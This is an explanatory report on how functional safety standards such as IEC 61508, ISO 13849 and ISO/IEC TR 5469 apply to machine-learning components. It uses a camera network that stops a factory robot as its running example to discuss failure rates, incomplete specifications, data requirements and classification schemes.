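# Standards for machine-learning components in safety functions: what can be specified and what research has not settled

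## How safety standards make a component predictable

Functional safety is the part of a machine's safety that depends on safety functions working correctly. For example, a light curtain cuts the power to a press when an arm breaks its beam, so it protects people only if its sensor, logic and switch all work at that moment. A fence around the press protects people without having to detect or switch anything. Engineers who build devices like light curtains follow standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). IEC 61508 covers electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems in every industry. Machine builders mostly use ISO 13849, which also covers hydraulic, pneumatic and mechanical systems. *Functional safety of machine controls* (Hauke, Schaefer and colleagues, 2019), a handbook from the research institute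 of the German accident insurers, reports that 90% of the 715 respondents to an ISO and IEC survey in 2012 and 2013 worked with ISO 13849.

Safety standards let an engineer rely on a part that somebody else designed. They were developed for parts that people describe on paper before building them. A learned component, such as a trained neural network, gets its behaviour from parameters fitted to data, and the established methods only partly apply to it.

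### Hazards, risks and safety functions

Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the Indian edition of an ISO/IEC technical report on AI in functional safety, reproduces the following definitions from IEC 61508. Harm is injury to people, or damage to their health, to property or to the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, and safety is freedom from risk that is not tolerable. A safe machine therefore still carries some risk, and what counts as tolerable depends on the context and the state of the art.

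Designers reduce risk in a fixed order. They first change the design to remove or reduce the hazard, for example by using a weaker motor or a wider gap. They then add guards and protective devices against whatever hazard remains, and functional safety belongs to this step. Finally, they tell users about any remaining risk.

In one example, a robot arm stacks crates in a factory. The moving arm is the hazard, and workers sometimes have to walk up to it. A camera above the floor films the area, and a neural network on a small computer decides whether each image shows a person in a marked zone. If it does, a safety controller switches off the arm's drive. The safety function is to stop the arm before a person who enters the zone can reach it, and to keep it still until the zone is empty. The camera, the computer with its network, the controller and the switch in the drive each carry out part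 of this function, so each is a safety-related part. *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022) gives two examples of safety functions, the emergency stop and the protective stop. The robot's stop is a protective stop because nobody presses a button.

ISO 13849 gives designers a decision tree for determining how reliable this function must be. They consider whether the injury would heal or would maim or kill, whether people are in the danger area often (say, more than once every 15 minutes) or for long, and whether a person could still get out of the way. The answers determine the required performance level (PL), from a to e. This example assumes that the robot's function requires PL d.

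### Failures by chance and failures by design

Egawa and Mariani distinguish between faults, errors and failures, which are often confused in everyday speech. A fault is an abnormal condition, such as a cracked solder joint. An error is a wrong value, such as a pixel that reads black when it should read white. A failure occurs when a unit stops doing what it should, or does something else. For the robot, the dangerous failure is an arm that keeps moving with a person in the zone, whereas an arm that stops for no reason costs money but harms nobody.

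Random hardware failures come from wear and physical defects, such as contacts that weld together or capacitors that age. A manufacturer with data on thousands of relays can estimate how many will fail in a given period, but not which ones. Systematic failures come from mistakes, such as a wrong distance in the specification, a valve that is too small or a reversed condition in the program, and every copy of the product carries the mistake. A systematic failure is formally defined as one with a deterministic link to a cause that only a change to the design, the manufacturing process, the operating procedures or the documentation can remove. Repairing or replacing the unit without such a change leaves the flaw in place.

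When engineers built safety functions from hardware alone, they worried mainly about random failures. When they began using software, they shifted their attention to systematic failures, because a program does not wear out.

### Calculated rates for hardware

For random hardware failures, the standards require the designer to calculate the dangerous failure rate, which is the average number of dangerous failures of the safety function per hour of operation. The calculation takes into account the lifetimes of the components, the structure of the circuit, the share of dangerous faults that automatic tests detect, and the precautions against a single cause, such as overheating, that disables two channels at once. ISO 13849 scores these precautions against a list of eight typical measures, and the designer must collect at least 65 of 100 points.

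The simplest case is one channel with no self-test. Suppose its three components have mean times to dangerous failure of 100, 200 and 200 years. Their failure rates add up to 1/100 + 1/200 + 1/200 = 0.02 dangerous failures a year, or about 2.3 × 10⁻⁶ an hour. To make this rate much lower, the designer adds a second channel, so that one fault no longer disables the function, and tests that detect the first fault before a second occurs.

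IEC 61508 grades the result by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4, and ISO 13849 grades it by performance level. Hauke and colleagues compare the two scales. The last column of the table below gives each band's upper limit converted to years of uninterrupted operation.

| Dangerous failures per hour | PL | SIL | At the upper limit, one dangerous failure in about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | a | no equivalent | 1 year |
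| 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | b | 1 | 11 years |
| 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | c | 1 | 38 years |
| 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | d | 2 | 114 years |
| 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | e | 3 | 1,140 years |
| 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | not used | 4 | 11,400 years |

Machinery standards do not use SIL 4, on the assumption that no machine poses risks that high. IEC 61508 also has a second scale, for functions called on no more than once a year. It uses the probability that the function fails when called on, which is between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 at SIL 1 and between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 at SIL 4. ISO 13849 covers only functions used more often than that, so the hourly figures apply to the robot.

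The hourly rates of dangerous failure for parts in a chain add up. PL d requires the robot's stop to have fewer than 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures an hour. If the controller accounts for 10⁻⁸ and the switch in the drive for 9 × 10⁻⁸, the camera and its computer must together stay below 9 × 10⁻⁷. *Funktionale Sicherheit von Maschinensteuerungen* (Hauke, Bömer and colleagues, 2025), the successor to the 2019 handbook, gives the standard's rule of thumb for designers who know only the levels of the parts and not their rates. Three PL d parts in a row still make PL d, but four make only PL c. The rule assumes that each part's rate is in the middle of the PL d band on a logarithmic scale, at about 3.2 × 10⁻⁷. Three such parts add up to 9.5 × 10⁻⁷, just under the limit, and a fourth takes the sum over it.

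### Prescribed methods for systematic faults

Such a sum cannot be calculated for mistakes in a specification or program, because nobody knows how many remain and a mistake has no lifetime to look up. The standards therefore regulate how the work is done. Under the 2023 edition of ISO 13849-1, the manufacturer must draw up a functional safety plan setting out activities, roles and responsibilities from the specification through to later modifications. Software developers follow the V-model, working down from the written safety requirements through system and module design to the code, then back up through module tests, integration tests and validation. On the way up, they check each level against the document they wrote for it on the way down. Before changing anything, they analyse what else the change could affect.

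Some rules are specific. For example, an ordinary signal may not overrule a safety signal, so a programmer must never join the two with a logical "or" to release a dangerous movement. The higher the required safety level, the more of these measures apply.

The link between method and result is weaker here than for hardware, because no formula converts a code review into a number of failures per hour. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2026), a draft revision of ISO 13849-2, bases its lists of safety principles on experience and on consensus among safety specialists. This is respectable evidence drawn from decades of experience with machines, but it concerns products that people developed in the customary way.

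Safety standards had to address complex components well before neural networks. ISO 13849 lets designers treat some parts as "well-tried" if they have a long record in similar uses. Microprocessors and programmable controllers do not qualify. Hauke and colleagues explain that such parts fail in many ways, some of them unforeseeable, and that their makers keep changing both hardware and software, which can introduce new mistakes. Designers are not allowed to treat these parts as black boxes with simple, known failures.

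### Why quality has to be stated in advance

Systematic capability is IEC 61508's measure of how far a part can be trusted to be free of systematic faults. It runs from 1 to 4, in parallel with the SILs, and expresses the confidence that an element meets the systematic requirements of a given SIL when its user follows the instructions in its safety manual. The equipment maker ABB lists it as one of three conditions that must all be met to reach a SIL, along with the limits on circuit structure and the target failure rate. An element with systematic capability 2 therefore cannot implement a SIL 3 function on its own, no matter how rarely its hardware fails.

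A machine builder typically buys the camera, the controller and the drive from three suppliers and never sees the design documents of any of them. The builder has a data sheet with a level, a failure rate, the permitted operating conditions and the limits of use. Under ISO's draft, someone who builds a previously validated subsystem into a machine need not validate its inner workings again, only whatever affects its connection to the rest of the machine, such as the settings of a controller's inputs. Assessors also avoid repeating work, because they examine the controller once and it then goes into thousands of machines that its maker doesn't know about.

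Parts with declared quality can be combined only if they fit at their interfaces, so that every output meaning "stop" reaches the next part as a command to stop. Combining parts in parallel is harder than combining them in series, because two simple parallel channels are not fault-tolerant if nothing detects the failure of one of them. Even so, buying parts with declared quality makes functional safety affordable for an ordinary machine builder.

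Like any other supplier, the camera's supplier can declare a failure rate for its lens, sensor and circuits. That rate covers parts that wear out or break, but not a network that overlooks a crouching worker while all the circuits are working correctly.

### How a network is trained, frozen and run

A neural network is a long calculation with a great many adjustable numbers in it, the parameters. For the robot's camera, development goes roughly like this:

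1. Engineers choose the structure of the calculation, that is, how many layers it has and how they connect. The parameters start at random values, so the network cannot yet tell a person from a pallet.
2. They collect images of factory floors, with and without people, and human annotators mark every person.
3. A training program runs the images through the network, compares each output with the annotation and computes a penalty for the mismatch. It then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty, and repeats this many thousands of times.
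4. The engineers try the network on images that they kept out of training and count its mistakes.
5. They freeze the parameters, which from then on no longer change. Software tools translate the structure and the parameters into a program for the camera's computer.
6. In the factory the program turns each new image into a score for "person in the zone". If the score exceeds a threshold, the computer signals the controller to stop the arm. A lower threshold catches more people and also stops the arm more often for nothing.

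In symbols, let *θ* stand for all the parameters, *x*ᵢ for an image, *y*ᵢ for its annotation and *f*(*x*ᵢ; *θ*) for the network's output. Training looks for values of *θ* that make the average penalty small:

*L*(*θ*) = (1/*n*) Σ ℓ(*f*(*x*ᵢ; *θ*), *y*ᵢ)

Each training step replaces *θ* by *θ* − *η*∇*L*(*θ*), where ∇*L* is the direction in which the penalty rises fastest and *η* is a small step size. Because *L* is an average over the training images, rare cases have little effect on it, even when they matter for safety. If 10 of 100,000 training images show someone crouching, those images supply one ten-thousandth of the terms in the sum, and getting them wrong adds little to *L*. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report from the US National Academies, describes a general tendency of learning methods to make more mistakes in rare cases in exchange for fewer in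 common ones.

### The steps that have no counterpart

Set beside the V-model, this procedure has gaps.

| Step in ordinary safety software | With a trained network |
|---|---|
| Write down what the software must do | Possible for the safety function as a whole; in place of a detailed specification there are annotated examples |
| Divide the task among modules, each with its own description | No counterpart: nobody assigns tasks to individual parameters |
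| Write code for each requirement | No counterpart: the training program sets the parameters |
| Review the code against the requirements | Possible for the program that runs the network; no counterpart for the parameters |
| Test each module against its description | No counterpart, for lack of described modules |
| Test the whole and validate the safety function | Possible, on a sample of situations |
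| Correct a mistake where it sits | No counterpart: engineers add data and train again, which can alter behaviour elsewhere |

The top row has the widest consequences because every later check refers back to the specification. The National Academies treat the training examples as the specification of a learned component and say it will always be incomplete, since nobody can collect data for every possible input. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), from the British professional body IET, takes the similar view that developers build AI by methods very different from those that safety standards recommend and will have to close the gap with other kinds of safety argument.

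The Bureau of Indian Standards text distinguishes cases by whether people can understand the model. The usual life cycle applies if an engineer sets the parameters of a simple formula by hand, and it can also apply when a program fits the parameters to data and engineers then analyse and verify them. The difficulty arises with models such as neural networks, whose parameters are often too complex for people to understand, analyse and verify. Even for these models, engineers can often treat the code that carries out the calculation like any other safety software.

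Failing to detect the worker also does not fit neatly into either type of failure. By the formal definition it is systematic, because no hardware has worn out, a frozen network gives the same output for the same image, and only retraining or redesigning the network will fix it. Yet it looks random on the factory floor, where it comes and goes with posture, clothing and light, and one could in principle count how often it happens. An engineer also cannot point to a faulty line of code, as with an ordinary programming mistake. The prescribed methods against systematic faults assume that a careful person could have found the mistake by reading, and the calculated failure rates assume physical wear.

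### Which documents contain requirements

ISO and IEC publish several kinds of document, which differ in how binding they are. A requirement is a sentence containing "shall", and a product or process must satisfy it before anyone may claim conformity. A recommendation uses "should". The same document can contain both requirements and advice. In the draft of ISO 13849-2, for example, the main clauses contain requirements, while the four long annexes are labelled "informative".

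An international standard is the most demanding to produce. It needs approval from two-thirds of the committee's active national members, with no more than a quarter of all votes against. International standards, such as ISO 13849-1 and IEC 61508, normally contain requirements. A technical specification can contain requirements too. Committees choose it when a subject is still developing or when they cannot yet agree on a full standard. A publicly available specification meets an urgent need and requires only a simple majority. It can also contain requirements, but it lapses after six years at most unless the committee turns it into a more permanent document. A technical report contains explanations, surveys and examples but no requirements, so nobody can conform to it. All these kinds occur in work on AI. For example, Egawa and Mariani list a publicly available specification on AI in road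 vehicles (ISO/PAS 8800) and a technical specification on automated driving (ISO/TS 5083).

International standards are voluntary until a contract or a law refers to them. European law refers to harmonised standards, which are European standards that the EU cites in its Official Journal as a way to meet a law's requirements. If a manufacturer follows one, authorities presume that the product meets the legal requirements the standard covers, which is called the presumption of conformity. Machinery has several hundred harmonised standards. The 2023 edition of ISO 13849-1 became one in May 2024, and manufacturers were given three years to switch from the previous edition. Hauke and colleagues point out that IEC 61508, which much of the field relies on, cannot become a harmonised standard under the EU's Machinery Directive. ISO/IEC TR 5469, the document on AI in functional safety that the Indian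 edition reproduces, is a technical report, so a camera maker can learn from it but cannot certify a network against it.

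## Specifying what a learned component must do

The buyer of the robot's camera wants the network inside it to detect every person who enters the marked zone. This is fine as a statement of purpose, and an engineer can trace it to the hazard, the moving arm, but it is hard to test. A testable requirement comes with a procedure that ends in pass or fail. For example, a tester needs only a signal source and a timer to check the requirement "The controller opens both contacts within 20 milliseconds of losing its input signal".

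Nobody can test the requirement "detect every person" until it specifies whether a gloved hand across the line or a worker's reflection in a polished cabinet counts as a person, how soon the output must change, and in what lighting. "Every" also allows no misses, which no finite number of trials can confirm.

In a requirement to detect people, the hardest word to define is "person". Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, suggest that there may be no specification for recognising a pedestrian. They point to evidence from psychology that rules only partly capture human categories, and that people also need examples. The National Academies likewise find it unclear how one would specify that an image contains a car. According to *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), engineers mostly turn to learned models because they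 cannot specify the operating conditions well. More diligence from engineers would therefore not be enough to supply the missing specification.

### Training data in place of clauses

Annotated examples take the place of a detailed specification for a trained network. The Bureau of Indian Standards text explains that engineers therefore cannot trace a particular behaviour to a separate clause, because the information is in the collection of examples as a whole. When the network overlooks a crouching worker, nobody can look up the requirement it violated or the image that should have taught it to detect the worker.

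Vagueness at this level also affects the safety function, because the specification determines what counts as a failure. If nobody has decided whether a hand across the line counts as a person, two assessors could watch the same recordings, count different events as dangerous failures and report different failure rates.

Engineers also cannot separate one part of the network's behaviour from another. In a conventional design, they assign one or more measures to each identified risk and usually design the measures not to interfere with each other. They can then test a door switch without thinking about the speed limiter. Suppose the camera's developers learn that their network misses crouching workers, so they add 5,000 images of crouching people to the 100,000 images they have and train it again. The retrained network may also give higher scores to low crates. If the developers raise the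 threshold to avoid needless stops, the score for a standing worker in a dim corner may fall below it.

The Bureau of Indian Standards text concludes that, in general, data added to address one risk has an uncertain effect that cannot be tested separately and that can be disturbed by data added later for another risk. This increases the amount of testing required. A team that addresses ten risks one at a time, and repeats the tests for all earlier risks after each retraining, runs 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 sets of tests, compared with ten if each measure could be tested separately and later measures did not affect it.

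### An early analysis from the car industry

Salay and colleagues found five problems with applying the 2011 edition of ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, to machine learning. The standard's definition of a hazard required a malfunction, so it did not cover a driver who stops watching the road because the assistance works so well. Its fault analysis did not cover faults peculiar to training, such as a poor training set. Its V-model assumed a complete specification. Its architecture rules assumed separate modules, whereas some developers were training single networks to steer directly from camera images. About 40% of its 34 techniques for individual software units, including a ban on using the same variable name for several purposes, did not apply to learned components.

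They recommend dividing functions by type. If engineers can specify a function fully, the standard can require conventional programming. For perception, it should require only partial specifications, together with requirements on the training set and measures of its coverage. One example they propose is that a pedestrian must be less than nine feet (2.7 metres) tall, which a developer can use to discard false detections.

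The example also shows the limits of partial rules. The rule "Every person is shorter than 2.7 metres" helps to reject things that are not people, which prevents needless stops. But the danger at the robot is failing to detect a person. Guarding against that would require a rule that anything with certain properties is a person, and nobody has such a rule for camera images.

Later automotive documents address several of these points. ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, including those caused by gaps in the specification. It calls for manufacturers to search for hazardous situations they do not yet know about. ISO 34503 (2023) provides a vocabulary for describing where and when an automated vehicle may drive, and ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) covers AI in road vehicles. Manufacturers using these documents start with an incomplete specification and search systematically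 for what is missing.

### Writing down the operational domain

The first partial substitute for a specification is a written operational domain, which states the conditions under which a component is meant to work. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, divide it into two parts. The first lists parameters and their permitted ranges, such as light level or the height of a stack of crates. The second describes how the parameters depend on each other. For example, a taller stack hides a wider strip of floor from the camera. Some ranges are easy to state, but Christensen and colleagues consider many of the dependencies, such as those involving weather, almost impossible to define in advance.

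Engineers also have to maintain the description of the operational design domain throughout development. *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) describes the difficulty of accepting different formats while keeping this description consistent and traceable from development to assessment.

Even a precise range may not describe what reaches the network. "100 to 1,500 lux" refers to readings from a light meter on the floor, but the network receives pixel values, which also depend on exposure, lens and floor colour. The meter may show 800 lux under both an overcast skylight and a low sun, although only the sun casts hard shadows that split a worker's outline in two. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* identifies this mismatch between the boundaries of the system's domain and those of the data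 as a key challenge.

A list of ranges also leaves out how often each condition occurs. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) bases performance requirements on the joint distribution of inputs and correct outputs, which requires developers to sample data from a well-defined and validated domain. A change in frequencies can raise the overall miss rate even when the written domain stays the same. Suppose the domain permits crouching, and a network misses one standing person in a million and one crouching person in a thousand. If 0.1% of the people in the zone are crouching, the network misses about 2 in a million overall. If 5% are crouching, because the crates now arrive on low pallets, it misses about 51 in a million.

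### Requirements on the data

The next step is to specify the data. The Bureau of Indian Standards text gives four questions for training and test data, all tied to the hazard analysis:

1. Does every safety-relevant scenario in the analysis have matching data?
2. Do the test data cover all reasonable variations of the situations that cause each risk?
3. Are they numerous and diverse enough to cover the possible states of the trained system completely?
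4. Do the results stay stable under variations that a person would consider the same case?

A committee could already turn the first question into a requirement, because an assessor can check it against a list. The answer to the second depends on who decides what is reasonable. No finite set of images can provide what the third requires if it is taken literally. The fourth concerns robustness, which needs separate methods.

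The National Academies want developers to specify the amount of training data and the dimensions along which it must vary, and say that this work needs new tools. To estimate the amount, developers train the component on increasingly large portions of a trial dataset and plot accuracy against the amount of data. Suppose the miss rate halves with every fourfold increase in data, from 4% with 10,000 images to 2% with 40,000. If this trend continues, reaching a miss rate of 0.1% would take 16 million images. At some point, handling the remaining misses elsewhere in the machine becomes cheaper than collecting more images.

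Annotations need requirements too. If an annotator overlooks a person in a test image and the network overlooks the same person, the test counts the network's output as correct. Both may well miss the same person, since a worker in dark clothing behind a dark crate is hard for either to spot. Test data must also be independent of training data. Holding out every tenth frame of a video does not achieve this, because the training frames on either side show the same worker in nearly the same position. The Bureau of Indian Standards text mentions controlling independence through the development process, tools, or separate teams or even separate organisations.

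For data quality, it refers to the ISO/IEC 5259 series, which was then in preparation. ISO and IEC have since published the main parts. Part 2 defines measures of data quality, including completeness, balance, diversity and representativeness, and Part 3 contains requirements for managing data quality in an organisation. The series covers analytics and machine learning in general, so it leaves the target values to the user. A camera maker can use it to calculate and report how balanced a dataset is, but it does not specify how balanced the dataset must be for PL d.

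### Detection tasks that can be measured

Machine safety has long had measurable requirements for detecting people, set out in IEC 61496, the series on light curtains, scanners and similar devices. IEC TS 61496-4-3 (2022), the part on stereo cameras, defines detection capability as the ability to detect specified test pieces. For whole-body detection, the test piece is a rod-mounted sphere, at most 200 millimetres in diameter, that represents the thickness of a body. For finger detection, it is a cylinder 14 millimetres across. The tests use black, grey, white and retroreflective pieces, near and far, at the centre and in the corners of the image, at speeds from 0 to 1.6 metres per second. The device must work normally between 100 and 1,500 lux and must not fail dangerously outside that range.

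The required probability of detection is at least 1 − 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, or fewer than three misses in ten million. Nobody has to run that many trials, because the figure corresponds to five standard deviations of a normal distribution of errors in measured position. If a device locates objects with a standard deviation of 20 millimetres, its supplier adds a tolerance zone of 100 millimetres around the detection zone, plus an allowance for systematic errors. The machine builder then moves the danger point further away. This extra distance does not correct classification errors, such as a network classifying a worker as a crate.

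These requirements are testable because the device only has to detect any sufficiently large object, not recognise a person. The single-camera devices in IEC TS 61496-4-2 (2022) have an even simpler task, which is to detect when something blocks the view of a fixed pattern, such as a chequerboard. Both documents exclude complex classification of objects. The group that drafted them was worried even about devices without such classification. It recommended independent expert review and considered the devices unsuitable for safety functions if the review could not establish a high level of confidence. The latest edition of IEC 61496-3 (IEC, 2025), which also covers scanners that monitor a three-dimensional space, still specifies test pieces with set shapes and minimum reflectivity.

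A stereo camera of this kind would protect the workers at the robot, but it would also stop the arm for every crate in the zone. The builder wants a network because it can tell workers from crates, but the test pieces do not measure that ability.

IEC TS 62998-1 (IEC, 2019) is a technical specification for sensors that protect people, and its scope includes telling people apart from other objects. IEC's *Varnost strojev* (2026), the draft that is to turn this specification into a full international standard, describes the guidance in IEC 61496 as clear but limited, mainly covering adult body parts under typical indoor conditions. The draft has clauses on object classes and environmental influences, gives minimum probabilities for a sensor's decisions, and includes an annex on children's body sizes. It notes that sensors in public places may also have to detect wheelchairs or walking sticks.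 A companion document (IEC, 2023) discusses physical properties that can represent a person, such as reflectivity and temperature, for sensors from radar to ultrasound. According to the Serbian standards institute, the draft was cleared for registration as a final draft in May 2026.

This is the closest match so far to the robot's camera. But the draft defines detection capability as the ability to detect within the limits of use that the manufacturer specifies, so much depends on how well the manufacturer has written them.

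### A specification for the robot's camera

With these substitutes, the camera's maker could write something like the following. The light range and walking speed come from IEC 61496, and the other figures are invented for the example.

| Item | Specification |
|---|---|
| Task | Signal "stop" within 200 milliseconds after any part of a person crosses the line; hold the signal until the zone is empty |
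| Place | One hall; camera fixed 6 metres above a level floor; zone of 8 by 6 metres, divided into six fields |
| Light | 100 to 1,500 lux at the floor, in four bands |
| People | One to three adults, moving at up to 1.6 metres per second |
| Posture | Standing, walking, crouching, kneeling or lying |
| Clothing | Dark, medium, bright or high-visibility |
| Visibility | Whole body in view, at least three-quarters of it, or at least half |
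| Dependency | The taller a stack of crates, the further it stands from the walkway, so that it never hides more than half a person |
| Amount of data | At least 50 test images for every combination of field, light, number of people, posture, clothing and visibility |
| Annotation | Two people mark each image independently and a third settles disagreements |
| Independence | A separate team records the test images, on other days and with other workers |

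This requirement is far better than "detect every person" because it tells a tester what to set up and lets a buyer compare two cameras. The machine builder can also design the layout to allow for the 32 centimetres that a worker at full walking speed covers before the signal comes.

A worker drops a label into an open crate and leans in to fetch it, with head, shoulders and arms inside. The camera sees the back, hips and legs, which make up more than half the body. The light is 600 lux, the clothing is dark, and an annotator would probably record the posture as "standing". Every parameter is within its range, so the camera should stop the arm. But the dataset can meet the whole specification without containing any image like this. If nearly all the people in the training images had a visible head, the network may have learned to detect people by their heads. The National Academies describe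 a similar case, in which a classifier distinguished bears from dogs largely by the snow in the background.

### Whether more detail closes the gap

One could object that the specification was careless, and that the maker should add "leaning into a crate" to the postures and collect the images. This objection has some force in a factory, where the operator decides who enters the hall, what they wear and how bright the lamps are. The National Academies also contrast the fairly predictable surroundings of an industrial robot with those of a self-driving car. A written limit is enough where staff can measure or control the condition.

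However, a more detailed specification requires many more test images. The table has 6 × 4 × 3 × 5 × 4 × 3 = 4,320 combinations, which at 50 images each makes 216,000 test images. Adding one more attribute, "what the person is handling", with six values, raises this to about 1.3 million. Testers normally avoid testing every combination by covering every pair of values at least once, which can take as few as several dozen combinations. They may then never test a particular group of three, such as leaning into a crate, dark clothing and dim light.

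The maker could instead exclude the case by stating that nobody leans into crates inside the zone. A light sensor can enforce a brightness limit, but a device enforcing this rule would have to recognise the leaning worker, which is the original problem. Without enforcement, the exclusion changes who is to blame for an accident but does not help prevent it.

A more ambitious answer is to derive the domain from recordings, so that it no longer depends on what experts remember to write down. Christensen and colleagues treat each recorded condition as a point *x*ᵢ whose coordinates are the measured parameters. Around each point they place a bell-shaped function *α*ᵢ(*x*), which equals 1 at the point and falls towards 0 with distance. They combine the functions as follows:

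*α*(*x*) = 1 − ∏(1 − *α*ᵢ(*x*))

If two recorded points give a new condition the values 0.5 and 0.4, its score is 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7. The condition belongs to the domain if its score reaches a threshold set using held-out data. When a condition known to lie outside the domain scores too high, the algorithm narrows the bell that contributes most until the score is low enough. The paper tests the method on synthetic data and an aviation case, and proves that the volume of the calculated region converges under stated assumptions.

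The method can capture dependencies between parameters that no expert would think of writing down, but people still have to choose the parameters. If none of them records whether a worker's head is inside a crate, a worker leaning into one has the same coordinates as a worker standing up, and the case falls in the middle of the calculated domain.

The National Academies describe many of the settings in which engineers now want to use machine learning as open worlds, where new things turn up even inside the domain. They also say that the usual checks for unfamiliar inputs assume that the training data vary in all the important ways that new cases will. Nobody can check this assumption before deployment. Even with a complete list of these kinds of variation, engineers would have to assume that the network behaves sensibly between its training examples. The Bureau of Indian Standards text warns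 that a well-designed dataset does not guarantee that training produces the intended behaviour. A list that is complete at delivery can also become outdated through drift.

A standard can therefore require a manufacturer to state the domain and its dependencies, link every identified hazard to data, have annotations checked and keep test data independent. It cannot reasonably require proof that the domain and the dataset are complete, because there is no known method for finding variations that affect a trained network but that nobody thought to list. The best available check is to have several teams write the requirements independently and compare them, as the National Academies suggest. Differences between the lists expose omissions, and good agreement is a favourable sign. But if none of the teams has ever packed crates, they may all miss the same case, such as a worker leaning into a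 crate.

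## Which existing software rules carry over to trained models

Even with an incomplete specification, the camera's maker has to write, compile and run a program. The rules for this work in IEC 61508-3, the software part of IEC 61508, list techniques such as code reviews, coding rules and module tests, and rate each one by SIL. ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), the technical report that the Bureau of Indian Standards reprints, compares these lists row by row with AI development. It also sorts AI technologies into classes, which the drafts of the next edition of IEC 61508 have adopted.

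### From the processor up to the parameters

TR 5469 divides a machine-learning system into layers. The table lists the main ones from the bottom up.

| Layer | In the robot's camera | Do existing rules cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Computing hardware | A processor or graphics chip | Yes |
| Machine code and its compiler | The instructions that the chip carries out | Yes |
| Libraries | Ready-made routines that multiply and add long lists of numbers | Yes |
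| Graph compiler | A tool that turns the network into fast code for one type of chip | Yes |
| Trained model | The network's structure and its parameters | Yes for the code that implements the structure, no for the parameters |
| Application graph | The plan that connects image capture, network and stop signal | Partly |

The lower layers can follow IEC 61508-3 because an engineer can state what each of them must do. For example, one library routine multiplies inputs by parameters and adds up the products. For the inputs 1, 2 and 3 and the parameters 0.5, −1 and 2, it must return 0.5 − 2 + 6 = 4.5. An engineer can review and test the code against this requirement without knowing what the inputs represent. The parameter −1, however, came out of training, and there is no requirement to check whether it should have been −0.8 instead.

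TR 5469 compares a network's structure, without its parameters, to a compiler or a software library. Like them, the structure must work correctly but contains little information about what the application is for, because that information is in the parameters.

The boundary is less clear in practice, because developers often round the parameters to fewer digits, or remove the least important ones, to make the network run faster. Suppose the threshold for stopping the arm is 0.50, and the network scores a crouching worker at 0.503 after training. The rounded version may score the same worker at 0.497, so the arm keeps moving even though the tool rounded as specified. TR 5469 calls for careful analysis of the losses from these changes, and the maker has to repeat the tests on the version that runs in the camera.

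IEC 61508-3 also covers development tools, and recommends ones that are certified or are trusted from past use. This is difficult for AI because developers mostly use off-the-shelf products. TR 5469 therefore separates tools that train the model, such as TensorFlow, from tools that convert the trained model into the final program, such as TensorRT, which is certified. The distinction makes sense because a bug in a training tool ends up in the model's parameters, which the maker has to test anyway. The IET still wants version control to cover third-party libraries, open-source code and AI tools.

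### Usage levels

TR 5469 classifies AI on two scales. One of them, the usage level, describes how directly the AI affects a safety function. The right-hand column below shows how the usage levels apply to the robot.

| Level | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | AI is part of the safety-related system, which can make decisions automatically | A network decides whether to stop the arm |
| A2 | AI is part of the safety-related system but makes no automatic decisions | A network looks for signs of wear in the drive's switch and alerts a technician |
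| B1 | Engineers use AI only during development, for a function that can make decisions automatically | An AI tool writes the controller's stop logic |
| B2 | Engineers use AI only during development, for a function that makes no automatic decisions | An AI tool writes the program that displays wear to the technician |
| C | AI is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | A network plans the arm's route, which changes how often people trigger the stop |
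| D | AI is outside the safety function and cannot affect it | A network counts crates on a separate computer |

If the stop reaches PL d only because the wear check finds faults in time, the check matters far more than its A2 label suggests, and TR 5469 notes that the evaluation can change with the role of such a diagnosis. Level C also includes AI that further reduces a risk that would still be acceptable if the AI failed. The network may learn only during development at levels A1 to C, but it may continue to learn in use at level D.

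### Technology classes

The technology class describes how far known methods can assure the technology. An engineer can develop and review a Class I technology using existing functional safety standards. Class I includes the library routines and simple formulas whose parameters an engineer sets by hand.

For Class II, existing standards cover only part of the work, but engineers can name additional methods that achieve the necessary risk reduction. Suppose a network replaces a slow physical calculation of the arm's stopping distance from its speed, load and reach. If each input can take 256 values, there are 256³, or about 16.8 million, possible combinations. At 100 calculations a second, engineers could compare the network with the slow calculation on all of them in about two days. This comparison would make up for the lack of rules in IEC 61508-3 for setting the network's parameters.

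Engineers know of no methods that are good enough for Class III. An example would be a single network that moves the arm directly from camera images, in any hall and around any people. It has far too many possible inputs to test them all, and there is no slow but correct calculation to check its outputs against.

TR 5469 combines the two scales in a table, which it presents as an example of a classification:

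| Usage level | Class I | Class II | Class III |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 to C | Existing risk reduction concepts apply | An appropriate set of requirements | No suitable set of properties and methods known at publication |
| D | Existing risk reduction concepts apply | Existing risk reduction concepts apply | Existing risk reduction concepts apply |

Developers have to put together the "appropriate set of requirements" from existing safety concepts and the literature that TR 5469 reviews, because the table does not list them. The entry is the same for all five levels from A1 to C, so the table does not show how much less is required of a route planner than of a network that stops the arm.

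### Classifying the robot's camera

The network in the camera is at level A1 because its output stops the arm without anyone confirming it. The chip, the compiled program and the libraries can be Class I. According to TR 5469, deep learning models are more likely to be Class II or Class III.

To justify Class II, the maker would follow a procedure with three stages, which are acquiring data, training, and producing outputs. At each stage the maker chooses desirable properties, methods for achieving them, and criteria for accepting the results. For the data, the property might be coverage of all postures, the method counting images, and the criterion at least 50 images for every combination of conditions. The maker must then show that all the criteria together fit the general limit on tolerable risk.

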